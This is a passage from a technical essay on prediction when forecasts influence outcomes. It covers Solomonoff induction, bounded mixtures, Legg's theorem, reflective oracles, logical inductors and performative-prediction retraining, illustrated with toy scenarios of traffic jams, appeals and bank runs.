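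CONTRARY is the same construction with drivers in place of the program. If the radio's predictor is computable, so is the record of jams, and Q is a rival that predicts the road perfectly. The predictor's regret against Q grows without limit, by at least one bit a day, whereas M's regret against every computable rival stays bounded on the road that M's own forecasts produce. This difference can't be seen from their losses alone, because a bounded mixture with a fair coin among its hypotheses also ends up losing about one bit a day, as M does. But someone with a copy of the mixture's code and enough computing time could have lost nothing on the same road, while no program could have done so on the road that M's forecasts produce.

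Adding Q to the mixture's hypotheses doesn't help. The drivers would react to the new mixture's forecasts, which Q does not compute, and the new mixture would have a new rival. Replacing M with a program matters much less in DRIFT and RUN, because the simple mixtures used there in place of M were computable, so a bounded mixture can behave in the same ways.

Filan and colleagues use Putnam's construction with a time limit. Suppose a program could approximate one of the speed priors in polynomial time. Then the sequence that contradicts its prediction at every step could also be computed in polynomial time. The speed priors make few errors on such sequences, but the approximation would be wrong at every step of this one, so no such program exists. In general, a predictor that learns everything in a class of this kind must lie outside the class.

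### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that its forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute M. The standard replies are that all versions of M almost surely agree in the long run and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that nobody can use both replies at once.

Putnam's theorem explains why two computable predictors can disagree for ever. A computable predictor gives the first n symbols of its own sequence D a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it gives the whole of D a probability of zero, while another computable predictor may give D a positive probability. For example, one bounded mixture may include the hypothesis that every symbol is a 0. Another, built on a more unusual machine, may need more than l bits to express that hypothesis, and its best alternative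 for a run of 0s may be a fair coin. After a million 0s, the first mixture gives another 0 a probability close to 1, and the second still gives it 0.5. Two versions of M would have come to agree on such a sequence.

One reply is to accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences, so that they would agree in the long run. But they would then all rule out some computable sequences in advance, and M was attractive because it assumes nothing beyond computability. Another reply is that a person's real probabilities could be M's, and the approximation only a tool for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical reasoner can have uncomputable probabilities.

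Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation of M, because within those limits the machine simulates nothing else. Calling a predictor an approximation of M is therefore uninformative unless one specifies the machine. Raising the limits does bring a bounded mixture closer to Solomonoff's ideal, which he regarded as a "gold standard", but this doesn't help a designer decide which of two approximations is better today. Sterkenburg would prefer that designers study the assumptions their methods inevitably involve.

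Neth and Sterkenburg seem right that no program inherits M's universality, but the speed priors still allow a more modest defence. For any process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the sum of the variant's squared gaps grows only logarithmically. Two versions of it on different machines must therefore give similar probabilities on all but a vanishing share of the symbols. This assumes that the data come from such a process, which is plausible for the weather but not for CONTRARY, where computing the road's behaviour means computing the forecasts.

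### Legg's theorem

M has a short definition, but Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no equally short program is nearly as powerful. In his setting, a predictor guesses a definite symbol each time, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of its shortest program.

The program for the sequence D consists of the predictor P and a few extra instructions, so D is at most slightly more complex than P. P fails on D, so if P learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, D must have a complexity of more than n bits. P must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits, even if it has unlimited time and data.

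Predictors of roughly this size exist. Legg's example stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print for ever. To predict the next symbol, it runs every program of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed past the end of the data. It then picks one whose output matches the data and predicts the symbol that program printed next. The stored number takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can calculate it.

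A simple predictor can still learn a great deal. Legg describes a short one that, after n symbols, runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first that fits. It learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so it can miss only sequences that take exponentially long to compute. CONTRARY produces such a sequence. Computing it from scratch takes about 4ⁿ steps, but the drivers don't have to do this because the forecast on the radio gives them the result of the long computation.

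Legg also shows that we cannot identify the strongest predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose that, for some large n, we could prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. This would give the predictor a short description, which is impossible because it must have a complexity of about n. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of machine and axioms, no such proofs exist beyond an n of about 1,000, and he concludes that work on very general predictors must become mainly experimental. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) see no hope for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data.

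### Following the formula or searching for a good score

Bounded mixtures and speed priors use M's formula, or one close to it, with less computing time. The limits change which hypotheses are included and how much weight each gets, but they don't add a step that compares possible announcements.

Karl had another method in mind, which was to search for a program of fewer than N bits that answers within T steps and scores best at predicting the outputs of other programs. When asked how to measure that score without already having an accurate predictor, he said one could in principle run all the test programs for an enormous number of steps. In practice, the rough predictor from the previous round would estimate the result. Legg's theorem limits what this method can achieve, because a predictor of N bits always fails on some slightly longer program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite.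 The search still selects predictors by their error. Whether it also selects forecasts for their effects depends on how it obtains the scores.

If every candidate faces the same fixed record, the search does not reward a program for influencing the outcome it forecasts. On a record from weeks when depositors were calm, a program that always forecasts 0.99 has a very high loss, so the search rejects it. Karl's test is of this type, because no forecast can change what a program prints. His claim that the finished predictor would be "not dangerous in itself" is therefore more defensible than it looks, at least with respect to the search.

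Now suppose each candidate publishes its forecasts for a separate year, and the search compares the resulting losses. In RUN, a program that always prints 0.99 has a lower loss than one that always prints 0.3, so the search keeps the program whose forecasts ruin the banks. In DRIFT, among programs that always print the same number, the search would choose one that prints about 0.84 or 0.16 over one that prints the correct 0.5. These programs are trivial and make no comparisons themselves, but the search and the program together do what an error-minimising predictor does.

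This result occurs when people react to a candidate's forecasts before the search scores them and the search compares candidates across different histories. If only the current best program publishes forecasts and the search scores every candidate on the resulting record, the comparison measures ordinary regret rather than policy regret.

Neither method fully controls what the programs do internally. A search on a fixed record might still pick a program that compares announcements by their effects. The comparison uses steps without improving the program's score, so a tight time limit counts against such a program, but it may score the same as one that only calculates probabilities.

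A system that runs many programs isn't necessarily just a predictor. The bounded agent in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* runs the same kind of list, also taking about 2^l · t steps per cycle, but it picks the output with the highest value instead of averaging.

### Whether an approximation can contain itself

Being computable doesn't guarantee that a bounded mixture contains a model of itself, although the commenter who conceded in 2011 thought that a computable approximation, unlike M, may well contain one. The mixture's code is short enough to be one of its own hypotheses, since "run all programs of up to l bits for t steps and average" takes few bits to write. But running that code takes about 2^l · t steps, and each hypothesis gets only t. With l = 40 and t = 1,000,000, the mixture needs about 10¹⁸ steps, so a hypothesis running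 the same code would complete about a trillionth of the work before time ran out. Raising t doesn't help, because the mixture's running time rises in proportion, and raising l widens the gap.

M's hypothesis class contains the function M(x), but a bounded mixture's class does not contain the bounded mixture, which is almost the reverse of what the commenter supposed. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* remarks that whether a mixture belongs to its own class is not important in itself for prediction. That is fair when forecasts don't influence the data.

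In CONTRARY, no hypothesis can compute the mixture's forecasts with a few bits and steps to spare, even by a shortcut that avoids running all the hypotheses. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program that computes the forecast and predicts the opposite would also be in the class, with some weight w. This program would be right every day, so by the regret bound the mixture could lose at most log₂(1/w) bits in total. But the mixture loses at least one bit a day, so its loss would exceed that bound after log₂(1/w) days, which is a contradiction.

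This proof covers only histories like CONTRARY, and a shortcut may exist on easier data. For example, once the forecasts in DRIFT have settled, a program that prints 0.5 reproduces them closely. In a more general example, Filan and colleagues found that computing Schmidhuber's speed prior takes more than polynomial time in general, but only polynomial time on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time.

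A predictor that raises its limits as data arrive can also have hypotheses that simulate its past. Legg's short predictor takes about 4^(n+1) steps on day n. On day 100, each of its hypotheses has 2¹⁰¹ steps, enough to repeat all the predictor's work up to day 49 but not the work of day 50. An exact self-model therefore covers only the first half of the record, and later days require a cruder model. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post expected the inner models to become cruder in much this way.

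The option that takes the least computation is to simulate nothing. A hypothesis can use statistical regularities in the mixture's output, for instance that next week's forecast is usually close to this week's. If the data include the announcements, it can use them directly. "The outcome on the road is the opposite of the radio forecast" is then a short and fast hypothesis that contains no model of the radio's predictor.

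Any of these partial self-models can affect the forecast. If a hypothesis estimates that the mixture will announce g, it gives the event a probability of r(g). In DRIFT, an estimate of 0.8 leads to a forecast of 0.68, which is nearer to the self-consistent 0.5. In RUN, any estimate below one half leads to 0.3 and any other estimate to 0.99. If such hypotheses have most of the weight, the mixture's forecasts will tend towards self-consistent values, which supplies part of the mechanism that Muehlhauser's argument lacked. But no step selects the announcement with the lowest error, so the mixture could end up at 0.3 or 0.99, depending on where the estimates start.

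How good these estimates can be depends on how well a short calculation can predict the result of a much longer one. Bayes' rule doesn't help with this, since it takes each hypothesis's probabilities as given. Logical induction addresses this problem.

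## Predictors whose hypotheses include themselves: reflective oracles and logical induction

Time limits keep a bounded mixture from containing itself. Removing them doesn't help, because a predictor that has to run every program to the end may never finish. Logical induction handles this with a program that estimates the results of computations it has no time to run. The problem is easier to understand in an idealised case where every program can use an imaginary device that reports what other programs do, including those that use the device.

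Computability theory calls such devices *oracles*, a term unrelated to the question-answering machines of 2011. The best known is the halting oracle, which reports whether a program ever stops. A mixture over all programs could use it to skip the programs that get stuck. But *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that a halting oracle covers only programs that don't use a halting oracle. The mixture would use one, so the oracle would not cover it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that a stronger oracle with deterministic answers only moves the problem up a level.

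### Answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solved the problem in *Reflective Oracles* with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The programs in their setting can flip coins, so each one outputs 1 with some probability. A query consists of a program and a number q. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program, running with the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above q, and "no" if that probability is below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a "yes". An oracle that obeys this rule for every query is *reflective*.

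The hard case is a program that does the opposite of whatever the oracle reports about it. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always print 0 if the oracle always answered "yes", and always print 1 if it always answered "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows any answer when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time.

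The first program shows why a consistent answer always exists. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to the program's query, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The oracle must answer "yes" if a is below 1/2 and "no" if a is above 1/2, and it may answer "yes" with any probability if a is exactly 1/2. On a graph of the required probability of "yes" against a, the line runs along the top until 1/2, drops straight down and continues along the bottom. It has to cross the diagonal, where the required and actual probabilities are equal. If the oracle weren't allowed to randomise, the vertical part would be missing and the line would jump over the diagonal, as the reaction function does in CONTRARY.

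Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many queries at once. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a suitable region a set of permitted points in that region. If each set is non-empty and convex, and the rule's graph contains its boundary, then some point belongs to its own set. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano take a point to be a complete list of the oracle's answer probabilities and the programs' output probabilities. This list is infinite, so they use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. A point that belongs to its own set gives a reflective oracle. The theorem guarantees at least one, and there can be many.

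Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs for ever without printing anything. A reflective oracle treats it as though its probability of printing 1 were some number between 0.5 and 0.8. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires a single such number for each program and input, with the oracle answering "yes" for every q below it and "no" for every q above it. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to one, so no probability goes missing as it did with STOP in the toy machine.

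### A mixture that is one of its own hypotheses

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use a reflective oracle to build a version of Solomonoff induction. They first replace each program with one that can't get stuck, because it queries the oracle about the original instead of running it. The replacement flips a coin. On heads, it queries whether the original's probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, and prints 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". On tails, it makes the same query but prints nothing, changes the threshold to 3/4 for "yes" or 1/4 for "no", and flips again. If the original's probability is 0.7, the answers at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 are "yes", "no", "yes" and "yes". The first heads comes on the first flip with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so the replacement prints 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7.

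To forecast, the predictor draws a program at random, with shorter programs more likely. It works out the probability that the replacement would have printed the data so far, keeps the program with that probability, and otherwise draws again. It then prints the next symbol of the program it kept. This procedure weights programs as Bayes' rule does. In the two-hypothesis example, after a first 1, the predictor keeps 90% of its draws of one hypothesis and 50% of its draws of the other, so about 64% of the draws it keeps are of the former, which is the weight that Bayes' rule gave.

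This procedure is itself a program that uses the oracle, so it is one of the programs it can draw. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that their version of the mixture belongs to its own hypothesis class and dominates every member of it. M's class contained the function M(x), but none of its hypotheses could calculate M's forecasts. With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can find the mixture's forecast to within a thousandth with ten queries, so the hypotheses can include a process that reacts to the forecasts. This predictor is called the *reflective predictor* from here on.

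Kakutani's theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't provide a way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that does. It lists all possible queries and, at stage k, holds tentative answers to the first k of them, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether the answers contradict the rule. If they don't, it extends them to the next query, and otherwise it backtracks. Because each stage has finitely many candidates and a reflective oracle exists, the search changes each answer substantially only a finite number of times, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle.

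A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can approach it in this way, without any guarantee of how close it has come. M's forecasts are also limit computable, so by this measure the reflective predictor is no harder to compute than M, even though its class includes itself. Limit computability also means that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to work out, in finite time, roughly what the search will finally answer about that program, and then do the opposite with certainty. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a variant that a computer could run, but it covers only programs that finish quickly.

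### DRIFT and CONTRARY with an oracle

According to Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, the reflective predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities on any process that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The argument is the same as Solomonoff's because dominance also holds here.

DRIFT can be generated by a very simple program that copies a random symbol drawn from the reflective predictor's own forecast with probability 0.6 and flips a fair coin with probability 0.4. If the forecast is p, the appeal then succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, as DRIFT requires. This program is in the hypothesis class, so the gap between p and 0.2 + 0.6p shrinks to zero, which means p converges to 0.5. If the program's complexity is 100 bits, the expected sum of the squared gaps is at most about 35, so the expected sum of the squared distances from 0.5 is at most about 217. For M, the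 regret bound only ruled out forecasts settling anywhere other than 0.5. The reflective predictor's forecasts do settle at 0.5, which is the forecast with the highest expected squared error in DRIFT.

In CONTRARY, the drivers' program queries whether the forecast is above one half and does the opposite. Any forecast other than 0.5 is then wrong by more than 0.5. Solomonoff's bound allows only about 140 such days on average if the program's complexity is 100 bits. On all other days the forecast is exactly 0.5, and the oracle's random answers send the drivers one way or the other. Suppose the hypothesis that describes the drivers has weight 0.9 and the other hypotheses together forecast a jam with probability 0.3. The oracle then answers "above" about 48% of the time, so that the road jams with probability 0.522 and the mixture comes to

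0.9 × 0.522 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.5.

As the drivers' hypothesis gains weight, the probability of a jam approaches one half.

This solves a slightly different problem from the original one. The drivers in CONTRARY hear the number 0.5 and all take the valley route. No program with a reflective oracle can react like that, because a finite number of queries can narrow the range of a forecast but can't distinguish exactly 0.5 from a number extremely close to it. The oracle replaces the jump at one half with a random choice, which makes a self-consistent forecast possible. Drivers who read the exact number off a display would still prove every forecast wrong, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor remark that someone could do this to a real predictor. In the drivers' case, the regret bound would keep the forecasts close to one half, as it did for M.

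### Which forecast the oracle gives in RUN

The depositors' program in RUN queries whether the forecast is above one half, then makes the bank fail with probability 0.99 if the answer is "yes" and 0.3 if it is "no". Once the reflective predictor has learned this, three forecasts are consistent.

| Forecast | How often the oracle answers "above" | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
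| 0.3 | never | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.5 | about 29% of the time | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | always | 0.0099 | 0.08 bits |

The middle solution exists because the oracle may randomise its answer when the probability of failure is exactly one half. If it answers "above" with probability a, the bank fails with probability 0.3 + 0.69a, which equals 0.5 when a is about 0.29.

The choice between the three kinds of solution appears as the predictor learns. Suppose the hypothesis that describes the depositors has weight w, and the others together give a failure probability 0.4. If w is 0.1, the forecast must be 0.39, because even certainty of a run would raise it only to 0.459, which is too low to cause one. Once w exceeds about 0.17, all three exist. When w is 0.9, the possible forecasts are 0.31, 0.5 and about 0.93.

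Each solution is compatible with the same prior, data and formula. The weights and the data therefore don't fully determine the next forecast, whereas they did in the earlier mixture of two coins, even though chance determined the data there. Learning more about the depositors makes this problem worse. The forecasts could even switch between solutions from week to week without violating the convergence theorem, because each new record of failures and survivals is a new input to the oracle.

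So the choice lies in which reflective oracle the predictor has. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that one can fix an oracle's answers to any set of queries and choose the rest so that they obey the rule. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.99 if the oracle answers "yes" to a query about the bank, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. We can fix the oracle to answer "yes" to that query never, always or about 29% of the time, and complete each of these to a reflective oracle. In the search that Leike and colleagues describe, the order of the queries and of the answers tried determines the solution. The search rejects answers that contradict the rule, and it never calculates a predictor's error.

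Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano applied reflective oracles to games, where the same thing happens. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. They show that players who use a reflective oracle to choose their actions always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. When a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, the theory of reflective oracles doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

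Their method of choosing actions can also turn the oracle into part of an error-minimising predictor. Let a machine choose whether to announce 0.3 or 0.99 in RUN, and let the value of an announcement be one minus its expected squared error. The values are 0.79 and 0.9901. An auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability

(0.9901 − 0.79 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.60.

The machine queries whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is "yes", so it announces 0.99 and ruins the bank. This machine and the reflective predictor could use the same oracle, but they differ in the auxiliary program, which compares the two announcements by their effects.

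### Hypotheses made from the predictor's own forecasts

The reflective predictor's class includes hypotheses that take its forecasts and revise some of them. Kusum uses this to answer questions that are hard for M.

Unnormalised M can fail to learn the earlier pattern in which every second symbol copies the one before and the other symbols are arbitrary, and nobody had bounded how long normalised M takes to learn it. With the reflective predictor, a hypothesis can revise the predictor's own forecasts by giving probability 1 to each copy and leaving the forecasts for the arbitrary symbols unchanged. This hypothesis has the same log loss as the predictor on the arbitrary symbols and none on the copies, so the regret bound limits the predictor's total log loss on the copies alone. If the description of the revision and the fixed constant add up to 50 bits, the predictor can give a copied symbol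 a probability of one half or less at most 50 times.

Kusum proves a more general theorem for models that give only a range of probabilities, such as "this bank fails with probability at least 0.3". The predictor's forecasts converge to the range with probability 1, whatever process within that range produces the data. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. The squared distances to the range then satisfy the same bound as the squared gaps in Solomonoff's theorem, with the length of the range's description in place of K.

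A range can also be a single number, so the result covers the random rules that Lattimore and colleagues left as an open problem. It holds only for the reflective predictor, and Kusum says that the question about M remains open. For the reflective predictor, if each week's data consist of an announcement followed by an outcome, the forecast of the outcome converges to r(p) in DRIFT and RUN as well, whatever process produces the announcements.

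Kusum's other main result is about *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of about 0.3 happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A Bayesian predictor always expects, by its own probabilities, that its forecasts will be calibrated. Kusum proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence of outcomes, even one that no program with the oracle could generate.

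Suppose the predictor kept forecasting 0.3 for events that happened 40% of the time. One of its hypotheses raises each of these forecasts to 0.405 and would do better by about 0.03 bits per event. After enough events, its advantage would exceed any bound. Dominance rules this out, so the predictor's average error on such forecasts has to approach zero.

The result applies only to tests in which the weight given to a forecast changes gradually as the forecast changes. This restriction matters in the original CONTRARY, where drivers react to the exact number. The forecasts approach 0.5, yet jams occur on exactly the days when the forecast is below 0.5. A test that sorted the days at exactly 0.5 would show that the forecasts were badly wrong on both sides. But a program that can only approximate the forecasts can't sort them exactly, so no hypothesis can exploit this pattern. Somebody who can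 read a calibrated forecast exactly may therefore be able to make a better one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles also solved a problem about learning in repeated games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who initially assigns positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy has a *grain of truth* and can learn to predict the opponent. The problem was to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

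Leike and colleagues give an example of a small class of strategies that includes the best responses. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If a strategy that copies the opponent's last move is added, the best response may lie outside the class. The class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses.

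A player in such a class can still have false beliefs about actions it never takes. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly show a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads and so wins only a third of the rounds. The second could do much better, but its prior makes it nearly certain that any change would end its winnings for good, so it never tries one and never discovers its mistake.

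*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Their hypotheses describe whole universes that contain them, so they treat an action as evidence about which universe they are in, whereas an ordinary agent treats its next action as a free choice, separate from the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it may cooperate where the standard theory requires it to defect. The paper proves that, given a grain of truth, these agents converge to strategies that are approximately best responses to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how their actions are related to other agents' actions. It also uses reflective oracles to construct agents that have the grain of truth.

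Treating one's own announcements as evidence is risky in forecasting. An agent might value a bank's survival and learn from the record of the well-informed operator, whose announcements had no effect. It might then announce 0.1 because it believes this makes survival likely. The agent avoids this mistake if its data include the accounts that the operator was reading, because the announcement then adds no further information.

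### Prices instead of an oracle

Nobody can build a reflective oracle for all programs, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor end by saying that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. For example, a bounded forecaster may know another forecaster's code but have no time to run it. Its probability for the other's output then has to reflect its own lack of computing time, even though the output is already determined.

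*Logical Induction* (2016) sets out a theory for such cases, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises it. A *logical inductor* is a program that gives a probability to every sentence in a mathematical language and revises the probabilities day by day, while a slower process proves more and more of the sentences. The sentences can be about numbers, the results of long computations or the inductor's own probabilities.

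The theory treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time and decide each day how many shares to trade, given the prices. The *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no such trader can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

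This requirement forces prices to reflect patterns long before anyone can check the cases. Suppose a fast program can pick out the true sentences in a list, but proving each one takes an enormous computation. If the prices stayed at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying the true sentences and collect a dollar for each as the proofs arrived. The prices of the true sentences must therefore rise towards $1 before the proofs arrive. If about one in ten sentences is true but no fast program can find a pattern in them, the same reasoning leads to prices of about 10 cents. A bounded mixture has no comparable way to anticipate results that its hypotheses haven't had time to calculate.

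The inductor has to solve a fixed-point problem every day to set prices the traders can't exploit, because their trades depend on the prices. If there is only one sentence to price, the inductor can add up the traders' demand at each possible price. If they would buy on balance at every price, it sets the price at $1, where buyers can't profit because a share never pays more. If they would sell on balance at every price, it sets the price at $0. Otherwise, it uses a price at which their purchases and sales cancel out, which must exist because the rules require demand to change continuously with the price.

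When there are many sentences to price, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Kakutani's, guarantees that suitable prices exist. The inductor needs only a close approximation, so it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices that keep the traders' combined profit on that day's trades tiny, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the allowed profit halves every day, the total stays finite. There are infinitely many possible traders, but the inductor can add them one at a time and limit what each can lose. Unlike the search for a reflective oracle, each day's search finishes, so the procedure is computable.

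### A sentence about its own price

Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below p. For p = 0.5, this is CONTRARY, with the sentence in place of the traffic jam. If today's price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer makes 60 cents a share. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a seller keeps all 60 cents. With a new sentence of this kind every day, traders could make unlimited profits if prices stayed away from 50 cents, because the inductor's past prices can be calculated and each sentence is eventually proved or disproved. The price therefore tends to p. *Logical Induction* states more generally that the inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and avoids the standard paradoxes.

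At 49.9 cents, the sentence is still true, and a trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents would make 50.1 cents a share. The criterion excludes this trader because its demand jumps at 50 cents. A permitted trader could buy one share at 49 cents and taper its purchases to zero at 50, buying only a tenth of a share at 49.9. The inductor can limit this trader's profit by setting the price close enough to 50 cents. Continuous demand has the same function here as a reflective oracle's random answers. Putnam's theorem still applies, so a program that runs the inductor and reads the exact price predicts all these sentences perfectly. However, that program takes longer to run than the inductor, so it is too slow to be one of the traders, which must be fast.

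For DRIFT and RUN, we can replace chance with digits from a long computation that no fast trader can anticipate. If the price of success in DRIFT stayed at 80 cents, 68% of the appeals would succeed, and a trader could sell shares at an average profit of 12 cents each. Only a price of 50 cents removes such profits. This argument assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. Kusum points out that without such feedback, the corresponding theorem for logical inductors guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

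In RUN, traders who have learned how depositors react will buy below 30 cents, sell between 30 and 50, buy between 50 and 99, and sell above that. Their demand is therefore zero near 30, 50 and 99 cents. The inductor can set any of these prices, depending on the order in which its search tries them. If the price hovers around 50 cents, it must be above 50 in about 29% of weeks, or traders could profit from the difference between the price and the rate of failure.

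### Whether resisting exploitation is minimising error

A logical inductor can reasonably be called an error minimiser, because losing money to a trader is a kind of error that corresponds closely to regret under log loss. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and, for each event, divides all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities, betting at the predictor's odds. Each event multiplies its money by its own probability for the actual outcome divided by the predictor's. After any number of events, the logarithm of its money equals the predictor's total log loss minus its own. A bettor using the hypothesis that corrected forecasts of 0.3 to 0.405 would turn $1 into about $6 billion over a thousand typical events. If a predictor prevents every such bettor from growing rich without limit, it therefore has bounded regret against each of them.

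But this is ordinary regret, not policy regret. Traders profit from the difference between a price and an outcome, not from making outcomes more predictable. If the price in RUN is 30 cents and 30% of the banks fail, no trader can profit from the fact that a price of 99 cents would have been more accurate. In DRIFT, the traders push the price towards 50 cents, where the squared error is highest.

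Unlike M, however, a logical inductor tries out possible forecasts before it announces one. For each price it tries, it calculates how much the traders could gain if the sentence turned out true and how much if it turned out false, and it accepts the price only if both amounts are tiny. This search could be mistaken for error minimisation, but it does not take into account which outcome the price would bring about. The reaction function influences the search only through what the traders have learned from earlier outcomes. An error-minimising predictor would instead use r(p) to calculate the expected error at each price.

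## Predictors retrained on outcomes they influenced

Engineers tend to fit a model to recent data, use it, collect the outcomes and fit it again, and they rarely build predictors as mixtures or markets. The data used for refitting may contain the effects of the old model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high estimated risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

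In the simplest case, a learner announces a forecast p for many similar events, observes how often they happen and announces that frequency as its next forecast. With enough events, the frequency is close to r(p), the probability of the event when the forecast is p, so each round of refitting replaces p with approximately r(p). Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure *repeated risk minimisation* because each new forecast minimises loss on the latest outcomes.

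In DRIFT, a learner that starts with a forecast of 0.9 then forecasts 0.74, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.55, approaching 0.5. Each refit moves the forecast 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. The expected squared error rises from 0.218 at 0.9 to 0.238 at 0.74, and approaches 0.25. Each new forecast fits the last round's outcomes better than the old forecast did, but it produces outcomes that are harder to predict.

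In RUN, a first forecast below one half leads to a forecast of 0.3 in the next round, and any other first forecast leads to 0.99. The learner then repeats that forecast in every later round. In CONTRARY, the mountain road never jams after a forecast of 0.9, so the next forecast is 0. The road then jams every day, so the next forecast is 1. The forecasts continue to alternate between 0 and 1 forever, each with the maximum squared error of 1. M's squared error on the same road approaches 0.25.

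### When refitting converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the reaction is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. For a single yes-or-no forecast, it is the steepest slope of r, up or down.
- The loss is *strongly convex* with constant γ if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere.
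- The loss is *smooth* with constant β if its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the outcome change.

If ε is less than γ/β, refitting converges to the same point from any starting model. The proof shows that each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Under squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of r stays below 1. In DRIFT, the slope is 0.6. If the first forecast is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a forecast within 0.01 of the limit after ten rounds, though eight are enough.

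Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. The need for strong convexity is the least obvious. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not strongly convex, and the reaction is very weak, r(p) = 0.55 − 0.1p. After a forecast of 0, the event has probability 0.55, so the forecast with the smallest expected penalty is 1. Forecasting 1 lowers the probability to 0.45, which makes 0 the best forecast again. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, whereas under squared error they would converge to 0.5.

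The theorem covers neither RUN nor CONTRARY, because their jumps make their sensitivity infinite. Refitting may still converge, as it does in RUN, though not always to the same point.

Even when all the conditions hold, retraining may approach the limit without reaching it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how, in practice, people stop retraining once the updates fall below some threshold. The forecast can then be further from its limit than the size of the last update. In DRIFT, the remaining distance is always one and a half times that update.

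*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining methods reach a stable point on a broader class of problems when they also use data from earlier rounds. Suppose an event happens with probability r(p) = 1 − p when the prediction is p, and the first prediction is 0.9. Refitting on only the latest round makes the predictions alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. Refitting on the last two rounds together gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.45, with shrinking swings around 0.5.

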